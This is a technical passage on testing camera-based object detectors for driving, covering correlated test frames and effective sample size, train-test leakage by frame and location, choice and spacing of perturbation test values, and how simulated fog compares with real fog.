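The usual formulas for chance error assume independent tests, but camera images are rarely independent. Images recorded a tenth of a second apart by the same car show nearly the same scene. If the detector finds a cyclist in the first, it will almost certainly find her in the second, so the second adds little evidence. The test images may also show scenes or streets from the training data, in which case a good score partly reflects memorization. Because of both problems, a test set of 30,000 images can provide far less evidence than its size suggests.

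### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a detector passes all of $n$ independent tests. Its true failure rate $p$ need not be zero, because a detector that rarely fails can pass a long series by luck. The probability of that is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

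For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives a simple rule:

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under this rule, 300 tests without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, and 30,000 support one below 0.01%. The railway target of one miss in a million requires three million tests. That is fewer than the 20 million in Wiesbrock's formula because the rule permits no failures, even by a good system. A system with half the permitted failure rate would pass three million tests without a miss only about 22% of the time.

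### Counting drives instead of frames

Now suppose the $n$ images come from a number of drives with $m$ frames each. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the results of two frames from the same drive. It is 0 if one result gives no information about the other, and 1 if the two always agree. If a single pass-or-fail result has variance $\sigma^2$, the number of failures in one drive has variance

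$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\,\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

With independent frames it would be $m\sigma^2$. The factor in square brackets therefore shows how many correlated frames it takes to match one independent test, and dividing by it gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose a hypothetical test set has 30,000 frames from 100 drives, with $\rho = 0.2$. Each drive has 300 frames, so the factor is $1 + 299 \times 0.2 = 60.8$, and the 30,000 frames are equivalent to about 490 independent tests. If the detector passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.6%, rather than the 0.01% that 30,000 independent tests would give. The table shows variations of this example.

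| Drives | Frames per drive | $\rho$ | Effective tests | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 300 | 0.05 | 1,881 | 0.16% |
| 100 | 300 | 0.2 | 493 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 300 | 1 | 100 | 3% |
| 100 | 600 | 0.2 | 497 | 0.6% |
| 200 | 300 | 0.2 | 987 | 0.3% |

Doubling the number of drives halves the bound, but recording twice as many frames on each drive gains almost nothing. With 100 drives and $\rho = 0.2$, the effective sample size cannot exceed 500, however many frames the camera records.

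One can check the 0.6% without the formula. Suppose failures occur only in occasional bad drives, where a fifth of the frames fail. If none of 100 tested drives is bad, up to 3% of all drives could still be bad, and a fifth of 3% is 0.6%. Failures spread more evenly over the drives would give a smaller upper bound at the same $\rho$, so the formula is conservative.

Choosing $\rho$ is difficult because a test without failures contains no information about how failures cluster. A tester has to either take the value from an earlier version of the detector that did fail or count only drives. Counting only drives gives a bound of 3% and requires no assumption about $\rho$, but it still assumes that the drives are independent.

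nuScenes, a public dataset from Boston and Singapore, has 1,000 recorded sequences with about 40 annotated frames each, so its test set of 6,000 frames comes from only about 150 sequences. If a detector passed every frame, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.05% if each frame counted as an independent test, and 2% if each sequence did.

Patel and Jung (2026) encountered this problem in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, when they tested lidar detectors on nuScenes and KITTI, another public set of recorded drives. They set limits on the share of wrong detections among those the system accepts, and checked whether a detector that met a limit in one condition, such as clear weather, also met it in another, such as rain. When they counted each frame as an independent unit, detectors appeared to exceed some limits in rain or at long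 distance. None of these apparent violations remained when they counted sequences instead, but neither dataset had enough sequences to show that a detector met any of the limits. Camera images from the same drives would have the same shortage of independent units.

### Neighbouring frames in both sets

Developers usually divide their images into a training set, from which the detector learns, and a test set. If they assign frames at random, neighbouring frames from the same video end up in both sets, which engineers call data leakage. With 70% of the frames in training, the chance that a test frame has at least one adjacent frame in the training set is 91% ($1 - 0.3^2$). *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) describes the effect in VisDrone, a collection of drone videos, where a model can score well by memorising backgrounds.

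In *D-LeDe*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2025) measured how much leakage can raise a score. They trained YOLOv7, a detector from 2022, on five sequences of the Cirrus dataset from Silicon Valley and tested it on the 1,790 images in the other two. They then copied 10% of the test images into the training set, removed the same number of training images to keep its size constant, and retrained the detector. They increased the share in steps of 10%, repeating each step ten times with a new random selection of images. The mAP was 0.486 without leakage, 0.595 with 10% of the test images in the training set, and 0.835 with all of them.

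The 179 images copied in the first step made up only 4% of the training set. Even perfect detection on them would have raised the mAP from 0.486 to only about 0.54 (a rough figure, since mAP is not strictly an average over images). The rest of the gain probably came from the neighbours of the copied images, which show the same cars and streets, so a few leaked frames can inflate the score for a whole drive.

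Babu and colleagues used this experiment to derive a test for leakage. The developer deliberately leaks 10% and then 20% of the test images into the training set, and if mAP rises by 5% or less in either step, the original split probably already had leakage. They tried the test on KITTI, with the first 5,231 images for training and the remaining 2,250 for testing. mAP rose from 0.852 to 0.856 and then to 0.866, so they concluded that the original split had leakage.

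That conclusion does not follow from the scores. Two rises of more than 5% would have taken mAP above 0.939, but it reached only 0.921 when every test image was in the training set. Any detector that starts this close to its maximum score would fail to show two such rises, with or without leakage. A direct comparison of the images is much better evidence. The team computed a perceptual hash for each image, a short code that changes little when the image does, and found 851 pairs of training and test images with identical codes, compared with none in Cirrus.

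Babu, Staron and colleagues (2026) later compared six driving datasets in *Evaluating Train-Test Data Leakage in Automotive Image Datasets*. They found near-identical training images for 25% of the test images in KITTI and 5% of those in ZOD. The other four (BDD100k, ONCE, Cirrus and SODA10M) had at most three near-identical train-test pairs each. The 4,513 pairs for KITTI equal the number of pairs at the two smallest hash distances in *D-LeDe*, so the 25% probably describes the team's own 70/30 split, not KITTI's official test set.

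Some splitting methods deliberately spread similar images over both sets. In *Exploring Image Similarity-Based Splitting Techniques in Automotive Perception Systems*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues compared four similarity measures for splitting driving images this way. Object detection scores were 12–47% higher with these splits. The researchers present this as better performance, but at least part of the gain is probably leakage, because similar images appear in both sets.

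### The same street on another day

Assigning each drive entirely to either training or test keeps neighbouring frames in the same set, but both sets can still include streets that the recording cars visited more than once. A perceptual hash will often miss this overlap because the same junction can look different when the light and traffic change.

In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined geographic overlap between training and test data for online mapping, in which a network draws lane dividers, road edges and crossings from current sensor data. The original nuScenes split keeps the frames of a sequence together, but they found that 85.5% of its test samples still lie within 5 metres of a training sample. The share is 41.9% in Argoverse 2, which covers a larger area in six US cities. They then split the data by region, with a similar mix of neighbourhoods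 in each set, and retrained the models. The mAP of MapTRv2, a camera-based mapping network from 2023, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2.

Each split has its own test set, so differences in difficulty could explain part of these drops. That explanation fits less well with another of their experiments, in which they trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, with about the same number of training steps. mAP rose from 61.5 to 86.4 on the original validation set but only from 26.7 to 27.2 on the regional one. The extra frames helped the network reproduce streets it had seen in training but hardly helped it on new ones.

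Leakage also affected design decisions. Training MapTRv2 to also estimate depth added 3.2 points on the original split but only 0.6 on the regional one. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

Memorisation should affect object detection less than mapping, because roads stay in place while cars and pedestrians move. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) trained SparseDrive, which detects objects, maps the road and plans a path, on the original and the regional nuScenes splits. Its mapping score fell by 59%, from 55.1 on the original split to 22.3 on the regional one, while its detection score fell by about a fifth, from 0.418 to 0.328. Here too the test sets differ, so it is unknown how much of the drop in detection is due to memorisation.

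### A comparison on the same scenes

Poh and colleagues removed this weakness in a study of planning. They used NAVSIMv1, a benchmark for models that plan a path from sensor data, in which 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each model once on the original split and once on a geographic split, then tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had seen in training. The benchmark's score runs from 0 to 100 and combines collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort.

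| Model | Input | Original split | Geographic split | Difference, same scenes | Difference, own test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and lidar | 87.45 | 81.39 | −6.1 | −2.1 |
| LTF | Cameras | 81.02 | 77.19 | −3.8 | −0.3 |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.16 | 89.72 | −3.4 | −1.4 |
| Ego-MLP | No sensors, only the car's own motion | 64.34 | 62.82 | −1.5 | +2.3 |

The last column compares each version on its own split's test set, as a benchmark normally would. That comparison would have hidden most of the effect because the geographic test set is easier. Even the model without sensors, which can't recognise a place, scored higher on it.

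The losses occurred almost entirely where a training drive from the original split had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points in those places and 0.7 elsewhere. The version trained on the original split also drew roads hidden from every camera nearly as accurately as visible ones, with an IoU of 0.654 for hidden roads and 0.659 for visible roads.

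Poh and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole drives instead of single scenes, which accounts for correlation within a drive. This was not always enough, because drives by the same car in the same area can also be correlated. At places without an earlier training drive, LTF appeared to do 2.8 points better with the geographic split, with an interval that excluded zero. The difference came from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore, and without them it shrank to 0.2 points.

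Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, disagree that models overfit to locations. Poh and colleagues report that Löwens et al. left Pittsburgh out of DrivoR's training data and found no drop on a newer version of the benchmark, which also contains rendered views from positions off the recorded path. Poh and colleagues repeated the test with DiffusionDrive and LTF on recorded scenes. Both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one elsewhere, while the model without sensors lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh.

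The two results are compatible because they concern different models and scenes, and nobody has yet tested whether the effect of a geographic split persists in rendered views. For recorded scenes, the evidence of inflation is strong, although the DrivoR figure rests on one training run per split. Another experiment by Löwens and colleagues shows how useful knowledge of a place can be. They replaced DrivoR's camera input with information stored from earlier drives at the same location, and it still scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither.

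The size of the effect also varies widely outside driving. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) reports that a detector found 32.7% of people with the published split of an aerial dataset, but 12.3% when it was tested on whole blocks of images it had not trained on. The comparison is exploratory because some of those blocks had been used to choose one detector setting. In *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026), random splits scored only slightly higher than splits by scene (0.913 versus 0.903, where 0.5 is chance), and did so in 20 of 30 repetitions. A developer therefore can't correct a score inflated by overlap by subtracting a standard amount.

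### What splitting by drive or place leaves

The right split between training and test data depends on where the car will drive. Suppose a system passes 98% of tests on streets in its training data and 94% on other streets. If 90% of the test set comes from familiar streets, the measured pass rate is 97.6%. A driver assistance system sold across a continent spends perhaps 1% of its time on those streets, so its true pass rate is about 94.0%. For a robotaxi that never leaves the district where its developer collected the training data, the true pass rate is 98%, and a geographic split would underestimate it.

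Splitting by place can leave a little overlap at the borders. Some sequences crossed from one region into another, and Lilja and colleagues divided these at the border, which put neighbouring frames in different sets. About 1% of their nuScenes test samples remained within 5 metres of a training sample, but this had a negligible effect on the scores.

Correlation within the test set is a larger remaining problem. Moving a drive from one set to another doesn't make its 300 frames independent of each other, so the effective sample size still depends mainly on the number of drives.

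A new split can also change the mix of conditions. In the geographic split of NAVSIMv1, Las Vegas makes up 55.6% of the test scenes instead of 33.5%, and Boston 14.8% instead of 30.7%. Neither mix was designed to match the driving of any particular fleet, so the bias from wrong proportions can remain after the leakage is removed. If a system completed a thousand drives in a thousand new towns without a failure, but all on dry days, the result would support a failure rate below 0.3% only for dry days.

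## How the choice of test values hides failures

Fog, rain and darkness vary in intensity, so a test set with the right share of foggy images can still be too easy if all the fog is thin. The tester has to choose which fog densities and sun angles to try, how far apart to space the values and how to combine them.

An invented detector shows how much these choices matter. Fog intensity runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (the densest fog the software can produce). The detector misses the car ahead at intensities from 0.32 to 0.38 and from 0.75 to 1. In the first range, this is perhaps because the grey car blends into the grey road. Each range is a failure region, a connected range of conditions in which the system fails. Together they cover 31% of the scale.

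| Test | Pass rate | First failure found |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.1 from 0 to 0.7 | 8 of 8 (100%) | none |
| Steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1 | 8 of 11 (73%) | 0.8 |
| Steps of 0.05 from 0 to 1 | 14 of 21 (67%) | 0.35 |
| Bisection | no pass rate | 0.75 |
| Every intensity | 69% | 0.32 |

In bisection, the tester halves the remaining interval each time. The detector passes at 0.5, so the tester assumes that it also passes at every lower value and tries 0.75, where it fails. All further tests are between 0.5 and 0.75, so none comes near 0.35.

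### The range tested

A tester who stops at 0.7 misses the failures in dense fog and reports a perfect score. The tested range should at least reach the edge of the operating conditions. Software engineers check such edges with boundary value testing. They run pairs of nearby inputs, one on each side of a limit, because many faults occur where a program's behaviour should change.

Dobslaw, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020), in *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, distinguish the expected boundary, which follows from the specification, from the actual boundary, where the behaviour changes. The test checks whether the two match. They did not match in the well-tested date library of the programming language Julia, which accepted the day after its latest permitted date. When the researchers entered the 31st of December a year later, the library returned the 28th.

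For a camera, the expected boundary might be a visibility of 100 metres, the limit of the ODD. The tester would try 105 and 95 metres. If the detector fails at 105, the manufacturer has claimed too wide an ODD. If it passes at both, the actual boundary lies in denser fog, and the tester has to try lower visibilities to find it. These extra tests are worth doing for driver assistance, since drivers don't switch it off at exactly 100 metres.

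Dobslaw and colleagues also look for boundaries that no specification mentions. They divide the difference between two outputs by the difference between the two inputs:

$$\frac{d(P(x_1),\,P(x_2))}{d(x_1,\,x_2)}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the program's output for input $x$, and $d$ measures how far apart two inputs or two outputs are. If a detector's confidence drops from 0.80 to 0.30 between fog intensities of 0.30 and 0.32, the ratio is $0.50/0.02 = 25$, and the tester would add tests there. But this only works if a test is already near the drop.

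### The spacing of test values

The chance of landing in a failure region follows from the spacing. Suppose the test values are a distance $h$ apart and the first one is a random point between 0 and $h$. A failure region of width $w$, narrower than $h$, contains a test value for a share $w/h$ of the possible starting points. The tester therefore misses the region with probability

$$P(\text{miss}) = 1 - \frac{w}{h}$$

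With steps of 0.1, the chance of missing the region from 0.32 to 0.38 is 40%. Steps of 0.06 or less always hit it. A hit is less likely when several conditions vary on a grid, because the test values for all of them have to fall inside the region at once. With steps of 0.1 and a region 0.06 wide in each condition, the chance of a hit is 36% for two conditions and 8% for five.

Widely spaced test values can also mislead testers about where in the range a gradual decline occurs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports that a drone detector's score fell from 0.492 at the lowest fog level to 0.114 at the highest, with the steepest losses early. A tester who measured only those two levels and drew a straight line between them would expect a score of about 0.30 halfway, which is too high. The detector still placed its rectangles accurately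 on the drones it found, but its confidence in the others fell below the threshold. A detector may start missing cars at different fog densities than drones, but a test that compared only "clear" with "foggy" would not show which densities.

Equal steps in a distortion setting do not always change the image by equal amounts. Wozniak, Segura and Mazo (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of AI-Based 2D Object Detection Systems*, measured this for chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that a cheap lens produces. They measured the distance between the original and altered images as $1 - \text{SSIM}$, where SSIM is the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. The distance was 0.223 at a setting of 0.25 but only 0.303 at a setting of 1, so about three quarters of the change came in the first quarter of the scale. A tester who used 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would therefore test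 four similar degrees of distortion. If the detector worked at one of these settings, it would probably work at several, and the pass rate would count nearly the same success more than once.

### The average first failure coefficient

Pettersen and Zhu use small steps to look for the first failure in each image. They took 100 images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from the COCO collection, and used image-processing software to add fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightness or darkness. (Whether such fog resembles real fog is a separate problem.) They tested four detectors that date from between 2015 and 2024: Faster R-CNN, YOLOv5s, YOLOv11s and a model from the Detectron2 software library. The search works as follows:

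1. Run the detector on the unaltered image and store the class and position of the object it finds.
2. Add the condition at a strength of 0%, then 2.5%, then 5% and so on, and run the detector again each time.
3. Stop when the class changes or the new rectangle no longer overlaps enough with the stored one. This strength is the image's first failure coefficient.

The average first failure coefficient (AFFC) is the mean over all images:

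$$\text{AFFC} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \min\{\,i : M(\phi(x,i)) \not\approx M(x)\,\}$$

where $T$ is the set of test images, $\phi(x,i)$ is image $x$ with the condition at strength $i$, and $M$ is the detector's output. A higher value is better. The two YOLO detectors scored almost the same overall:

| Condition | YOLOv5s | YOLOv11s |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Fog | 59.0% | 61.1% |
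| Sun flare | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Rain | 39.4% | 40.3% |
| Brightness | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Shadow | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Snow | 19.3% | 15.1% |
| Average | 43.0% | 43.5% |

Faster R-CNN did much better, averaging 71.9%. It reached 70% in fog and 98.8% in darkness, and added brightness did not make it fail even at full strength. Pettersen and Zhu also trained detectors on images with added weather. This improved the detectors' robustness at first, but training for too long reduced it in some conditions.

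The darkness scores also show the effect of range. If a detector still finds its object at the top of the scale, the scale ends before the detector's limit, and the coefficient reflects the software's definition of "100% dark". Pettersen and Zhu point out that someone has to convert the strengths into physical units, such as metres of visibility, before they can serve as limits for driving.

Pettersen and Zhu suggest treating the average strength at which images first fail as a safe limit, so one would expect Faster R-CNN to fail in fog above 70%. But many images fail below the average. The fog strength at which Detectron2 first failed had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and two other combinations of detector and condition had standard deviations above 30. If Faster R-CNN's results were normally distributed around 70% with the same standard deviation as Detectron2's, a fifth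 of the images would fail in fog below 50% and one in twenty below 29%. They recognise the problem and propose using the standard deviation alongside the average. The strength at which 5% of the images have failed would be a more direct basis for a limit.

They also score only the object the detector recognises best in each image. Fog may hide a pedestrian but leave a large car directly ahead visible, so the coefficient can stay high.

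### The detector as its own reference

The search compares the detector's output with its output on the clear image, so nobody has to label anything by hand. But an object the detector misses in clear weather can never count as a failure in fog. Suppose there are 100 pedestrians, and a detector finds 60 of them on clear images and 54 of those 60 in light fog. Measured against its clear-image output, it has kept 90% of its detections, but it has found only 54% of the pedestrians. Labeling a pedestrian as a pole in both images also counts as a success.

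The search can also make the opposite error, recording a failure when a slight change of light corrects a mistake, though this is probably less common. Labelling the 100 images by hand would remove both errors, and a detector that misses the object in the clear image would then get a coefficient of zero.

### Whether failures are monotonic

With steps of 2.5%, each image needs up to 41 runs per condition and detector. Pettersen and Zhu's whole experiment used 57,400 altered images and took just under 11 hours on a desktop computer. Bisection would need about six runs instead of 41, but it is only valid if failures are monotonic, meaning that a detector that fails at one strength also fails at every greater one. Pettersen and Zhu leave open whether detectors behave this way.

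Steadily declining average scores, such as those in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, don't rule out that individual images fail at one strength and pass again at a higher one. Suppose that, of 100 images, ten fail only between strengths of 0.3 and 0.4, and another 20 fail from 0.4 upwards. The pass rate falls steadily from 100% to 90% to 80%, even though ten images recover at 0.4.

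The evidence is better for distance than for weather. Vassilev and colleagues drove a real car at 10 mph towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. The average confidence of their five detectors stayed above 0.75 from about 28 to 12 metres, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and returned to above 0.75 at about 7 metres. Tests at 24, 18, 12 and 6 metres would probably all have passed.

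Pettersen and Zhu found sudden drops in confidence at two particular strengths of rain and attributed them to how the image-altering software draws rain. A detector might therefore fail and recover because the software changed the rain in the image abruptly.

A tester can still use bisection and then check evenly spaced values below the result. In the invented example, 13 extra runs between 0 and 0.75 are enough to hit any failure region at least 0.06 wide. This takes more runs than bisection alone but far fewer than a search in steps of 0.01. The tester still has to decide how narrow a region is worth looking for.

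### Averages over severity levels

Many benchmarks average the score over several severities, as Michaelis and colleagues did with five. The result then depends partly on how mild the chosen levels are. Suppose a detector scores 0.72 on clean images and 0.70, 0.66, 0.58, 0.40 and 0.15 at five increasing levels of fog. The average over the fog levels is 0.50, or 69% of the clean score. If the tester adds two even milder levels, at which the detector scores 0.71, the average rises to 78% of the clean score, although the same detector still scores only 0.15 in the densest fog.

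Averaging over different conditions also hides failures. Faster R-CNN averages 71.9% overall, but this includes near-perfect results for brightness and darkness, and its average over the other five conditions is 61%. The YOLO detectors average about 43%, but in snow they first fail at an average strength of 15% to 19%. Testers can avoid this problem by publishing the score for each condition and severity, which they already have.

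### Conditions varied singly or together

A tester who varies one condition at a time can miss a failure completely. Suppose fog and darkness each range from 0 to 1, and a detector fails whenever their sum exceeds 1.2. It never fails in daylight fog or on a clear night, so testing one condition at a time gives a pass rate of 100%, yet it fails in 32% of all combinations. On a grid with settings of 0, 0.5 and 1 for both conditions, it fails in three of the nine combinations. With settings of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, it fails in only one of the nine, because the grid leaves out the most severe fog and darkness.

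Vassilev and colleagues used similar settings in their first set of stop-sign tests, in which a car approached the sign at 30 mph in CARLA, a driving simulator. They combined three levels each of cloud, rain and fog (0%, 33% and 67%) with three sun heights, three sun directions and four levels of obstruction, which made $3^5 \times 4 = 972$ scenarios. In each scenario, they tested five detectors released before 2025 against their 0.75 confidence criterion at a stopping distance of 25.55 metres.

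The detectors met it in many scenarios. Fog and a low sun did the most harm among the weather settings. Vassilev and colleagues describe four failures in detail, all with a parked ambulance that partly hid the sign:

| Weather | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | about 0 | 13.6 m |
| Night, heavy rain | about 0 | 12.6 m |
| Day, cloud, heavy rain | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
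| Night, cloud, rain and fog | about 0 | 11–12 m |

In these four examples, the ambulance alone accounts for most of the delay, although the last case is presented as a compounding of several problems. In clear weather, the detectors recognised the sign well before the stopping distance when the ambulance was absent, but had to be within 13.6 metres when it was present. The worst weather reduced that distance by only about another two metres, so a test of the ambulance on a clear day would have revealed most of the danger. These four scenarios are only a selection, and others may show stronger interactions.

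The second set had 1,056 harsher scenarios, which used the simulator's full range of weather and added trees, bushes, poles, graffiti and altered signs. In one scenario, with glare and an altered sign, the average confidence was 0.20 at 28.6 metres, 0.82 at 19.6 metres and 0.40 at 16.6 metres. It stayed high only within about 8 metres. A tester who measured only at 19.6 metres would have recorded a pass.

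In their simulated tests, Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance even for heavy rain, when the car needs about 50 metres to stop. A detector that recognised the sign at 30 metres in the rain would have met their criterion, but the car would have driven past the sign. A rain test that changes the image but not the stopping distance therefore makes the system look safer than it is.

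Vassilev and colleagues call the number of combinations a fundamental limitation of their design. They used a coarse grid of three settings per weather condition because four would have required 4,096 scenarios and ten would have required 400,000. An isolated failure region that covers 10 percentage points of fog density has a 70% chance of falling between grid values 33 points apart.

### The shape of a failure region

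When two or more conditions vary, the shape of a failure region also matters. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) describes three shapes: compact blocks, long narrow strips and scattered points. Several independent studies found that failures in conventional programs tend to cluster in connected regions, and blocks and strips seem to be more common than points.

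A regular grid is a poor way to find failures that lie in a strip parallel to one of its axes. Suppose a detector fails at fog intensities from 0.32 to 0.38, regardless of sun height. A grid of ten fog values and ten sun heights requires 100 tests but covers only ten fog values, so the chance of missing the strip is 40%. Testing 100 random combinations instead covers 100 different fog values and reduces that chance to 0.2% ($0.94^{100}$).

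Adaptive random testing improves on purely random testing by spreading the tests out, on the reasoning that a point close to a passed test will probably pass as well. The tester draws several random candidates and runs the one farthest from its nearest previous test. For example, after tests at fog intensities of 0.1 and 0.8, if the candidates are 0.2, 0.45 and 0.9, the next test is at 0.45. In experiments with 12 programs that contained planted errors, this method needed up to 50% fewer tests than purely random testing to find the first failure.

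Those were numerical programs, and the failure regions of neural networks may not be as compact. Dobslaw and colleagues add that the distance calculations often take so long that plain random testing achieves more in the same time. This should matter less in driving simulation, where a single test is slow anyway. Evenly spread tests don't match the mix of conditions on the road, so their pass rate needs the same weighting as that of any other unrepresentative test set.

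### Random values and searched values

A tester can draw values at random or search for the ones that most reduce a detector's performance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*. Bird's-eye-view detectors combine images from several cameras into a map of the objects around the car. The team changed the images' colours, shifted and scaled the images by up to 10%, or added motion blur, with separate settings for each camera.

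Their search needs no access to the inside of the detector. It divides the range of settings into parts, tries the middle of each, and then subdivides the parts that look most damaging or that it has explored least. For comparison, they also tried random settings and kept the worst, and they tested fixed settings at both ends of the range. The search and the random trials each had at most 2,000 attempts. The table gives the average number of detections that still matched a real object in five frames from nuScenes, for PETR, a detector from 2022:

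| Settings | Colour | Shift and scale | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| Fixed, worse end of the range | 23.4 | 19.2 | 36.0 |
| Random, worst found | 24.4 | 19.6 | 23.6 |
| Searched | 23.2 | 14.4 | 21.4 |

The detector lost 15 to 17 matches under motion blur in some directions, but only about two at the fixed settings, which used the same amount of blur. Judged by those settings alone, motion blur would seem almost harmless. The most damaging setting was therefore inside the range rather than at its end, where a tester would naturally look. Most of the difference came from trying many settings. The search algorithm added only the last two lost matches, and for colour it made practically no difference.

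An ordinary benchmark draws one or a few random settings per image, which is a much milder test than using the worst of 2,000. On the full validation set of 6,019 frames, Wang and colleagues gave the random method five attempts per frame. The mAP of a small version of BEVFormer, another detector from 2022, fell from 0.132 to 0.120 with random blur and to 0.007 with searched blur. The mAP of a version that also uses earlier frames fell from 0.370 to 0.299 with random blur and to 0.255 with searched blur. The comparison favours the search because it had more attempts at each frame where it ran, but the team ran it on only two frames per scene and reused the settings for the frames in between.

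Searching for test values can also change which detector looks better. On unaltered images, the largest version of PETR had a slightly higher mAP than a version of PolarFormer (0.380 against 0.367). With searched colours, its mAP was much lower (0.184 against 0.282). BEVDet, which had coped well with random distortions in earlier work, fell to exactly zero under all three kinds of change. Wang and colleagues suspect this is due to the way its developers altered its training images. A score of exactly zero under three such different changes is odd enough that someone should repeat the test.

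### Are searched failures too rare to matter?

A search does not account for how often a setting occurs. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, each camera's image could be blurred in a different direction, whereas on a real car the same movement blurs all the images. Some of the worst combinations may never occur on a road. Giving them the same weight as ordinary images in a pass rate would make the system look much less robust than it is.

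But a rare condition can still matter in a large fleet. If a failure requires conditions that occur on one trip in a million, a million cars that each make two trips a day will meet them about twice a day. Some conditions are rare across the fleet but permanent for one car. If a workshop fits a camera slightly askew, every image from that car is shifted. The searched settings also kept doing damage over many frames, which suggests that at least some of them are more than momentary coincidences.

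The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat a failure found by searching as typical, but it is not a reason to avoid searching. After finding a failure, a tester can run more tests around it to see how far the failure region extends, and use operating data to estimate how often a car enters that region. Suppose a search finds a failure at a fog intensity of 0.35, and further tests put the region's edges at 0.32 and 0.38. If the car spends 0.2% of its driving in such fog, the region lowers the pass rate by 0.2 percentage points. The region may still be the most important result of the test if the failures include a missed pedestrian.

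### Choosing perturbations in two industrial cases

Wozniak, Segura and Mazo had to decide which perturbations were worth testing in two industrial cases, a roadside camera system from Lacroix that detects vehicles and pedestrians at junctions and an experimental detector for lesions in CT scans. Testing cameras mounted in vehicles involves the same choices. An earlier study of the roadside system, *Robustness Testing of a Machine Learning-based Road Object Detection System*, had compared it with reference models and found that both its robustness and the metrics needed improvement.

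The main lesson was that general-purpose distortions are not enough and that choosing the distortions requires people who know the equipment. For the roadside system, Lacroix worried most about new cameras, because each city might install a different model, so the tests concentrated on lens and image-processing faults. The training images included night scenes, but all 2,645 test images were from daytime. For the scans, a practitioner helped the team estimate how often each fault occurs: shifted lines of pixels in 20% of images, changed contrast in 15%, and motion blur in 10%. The team then altered the test images in roughly these proportions.

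They also rank conditions by risk, which is the product of three scores from 1 to 5: the system's exposure to the condition, the condition's likelihood and the severity of a failure. A roadside camera with too slow a shutter scores $1 \times 2 \times 5 = 10$. This fault is unlikely because technicians test each camera before use, but it would blur every image until someone replaced or recalibrated the camera. A frequent nuisance with scores of 5, 4 and 1 would get 20 and rank higher. The product has the same weakness as the rarity objection, because a condition that could kill someone can rank low. A tester can avoid this by testing every condition with a severity of 5, whatever its total.

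Wozniak, Segura and Mazo also found that random settings make one altered test set harder than the next, and that the same change of contrast can affect two images very differently. They therefore set the permitted loss of performance according to the distance $d$ between the original and the altered images. For the scans, the limit was

$$\varepsilon(d) = \begin{cases} 0.01 & \text{if } d \le 0.25 \\ d & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

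A domain expert chose a distance of 0.25 as the threshold at which the altered images become significantly harder for a person to read. The measured distance was 0.154, below this threshold, but the detector's average precision fell from 0.340 to 0.246. The detector failed because this drop of 0.094 was more than nine times the allowed loss.

The same loss would have passed if the alterations had been harsher. At a distance of 0.26, the permitted loss jumps from 0.01 to 0.26, which is three quarters of the detector's original score. A developer could turn a fail into a pass by distorting the images more, as long as the detector's loss stayed below the new limit. A limit that rose gradually from 0.01 would prevent this.

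## Altered images, test tracks and real roads

Image software produced much of the fog and rain in these tests. A pass at "fog, severity 3" is evidence about driving only if the altered images are about as hard for the detector as photographs of some real fog. On a test track, the camera, the car and the darkness are real, but the pedestrian is a dummy. Public roads have real pedestrians too, but testers can't repeat a scene exactly or control the weather.

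### How software imitates fog, rain and darkness

Fog scatters light on its way to the camera, so distant objects fade more than near ones. A common model for the brightness of a pixel is

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-3d/V}$$

Here $J$ is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, $d$ is the distance to the object, and $t$ is the share of contrast that remains. The visibility $V$ is the distance at which $t$ has dropped to about 5%. When visibility is 100 metres, a car keeps 41% of its contrast at 30 metres but only 17% at 60 metres.

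Simple software ignores distance. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, describe their fog as a reduction in the image's contrast and saturation. Suppose a program leaves 40% of the contrast everywhere in the image. The real fog that would do the same depends on how far away the object is:

| Distance of the car | Visibility at which real fog leaves 40% of its contrast |
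|---|---|
| 20 m | about 65 m |
| 50 m | about 160 m |
| 100 m | about 330 m |

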